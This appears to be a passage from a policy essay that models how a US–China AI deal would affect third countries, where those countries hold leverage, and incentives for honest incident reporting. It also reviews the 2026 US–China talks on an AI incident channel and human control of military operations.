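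A deal between the United States and China can hurt smaller countries in two ways. First, some of them might have had a slight chance of winning the race. If a third group of countries had a 10% chance, it could insist on at least 2.5 units in a three-way deal. If the United States and China joined forces, the group's chance would vanish and it could insist on nothing. Second, other countries benefit from the rivalry. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that both powers want as a customer can ask for good terms, and it would lose that advantage if they agreed to stay out of each other's markets.

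The race could be worse for these countries, though, since it might leave them facing a single dominant power with no rival to turn to. A two-power deal is better for them than that, and could be far better if it gave them a share. If two cautious rivals with even odds gave 20% of the prize to the rest of the world, each would keep 4,000 units and lose only 0.1 points of utility. They could give away 90% and still be better off than if they had raced. Unless racing was dangerous, risk-neutral rivals would expect to do worse by giving any of the prize away than by racing, so other countries have their own reason to hope that both powers are cautious.

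The two powers may not include other countries in a deal out of generosity alone. Other countries now have some leverage, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. They could refuse to supply the two powers if a deal left them out, or offer to host an inspection system that neither power trusts the other to run. This leverage may disappear once AI helps the two powers make everything themselves, so third countries, like a power that is behind in the race, should bargain early.

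Outsiders would also need to trust whatever inspections the two powers set up. In the design with two extra processors on each chip, outsiders can rely on the result unless the two blocs collude to deceive them. A deal to divide the world would make collusion more likely, so outsiders would want their own inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The talks between the US and China in 2026 have been far more modest than any of these proposals. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

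Xi Jinping then visited Washington. China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

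A week after the summit, Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the November talks to go further, with the two countries exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

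Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. This goes further than a statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general remark that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions agreed testing methods or a definition of an incident. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

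None of this comes close to an alternative to the race, because it divides nothing between the two sides and neither gives up any chance of winning. That is also why it was easy to approve and required no vote in the Senate.

The incident channel could still be useful if both sides had a reason to use it honestly. A warning about a dangerous failure makes a shared disaster less likely, but it may also help the rival catch up. In the earlier example, the race carried a 15% chance of ruin, and ruin was valued at 0.001 units. A cautious state at even odds should then send the warning if doing so lowers the chance of ruin by at least 0.7 percentage points for each percentage point of winning chance it gives up. A risk-neutral state would need a reduction of at least 1.7 points. Both governments should therefore be willing to report the worst incidents but tempted to keep quiet about minor ones,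 which is a reason to write down a reporting threshold instead of leaving it to each side's judgement.

The promise about military decisions is harder to check. A weapon that waits for a human order and one that doesn't can look identical from outside, and a software update could turn one into the other. Neither side would know that the other had broken the promise until a war began, and perhaps not even then. The promise is useful mainly because it gives officials on both sides something specific to work out together.

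A serious deal would most need to divide computing capacity, and the US and Chinese governments are moving further apart on it. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.
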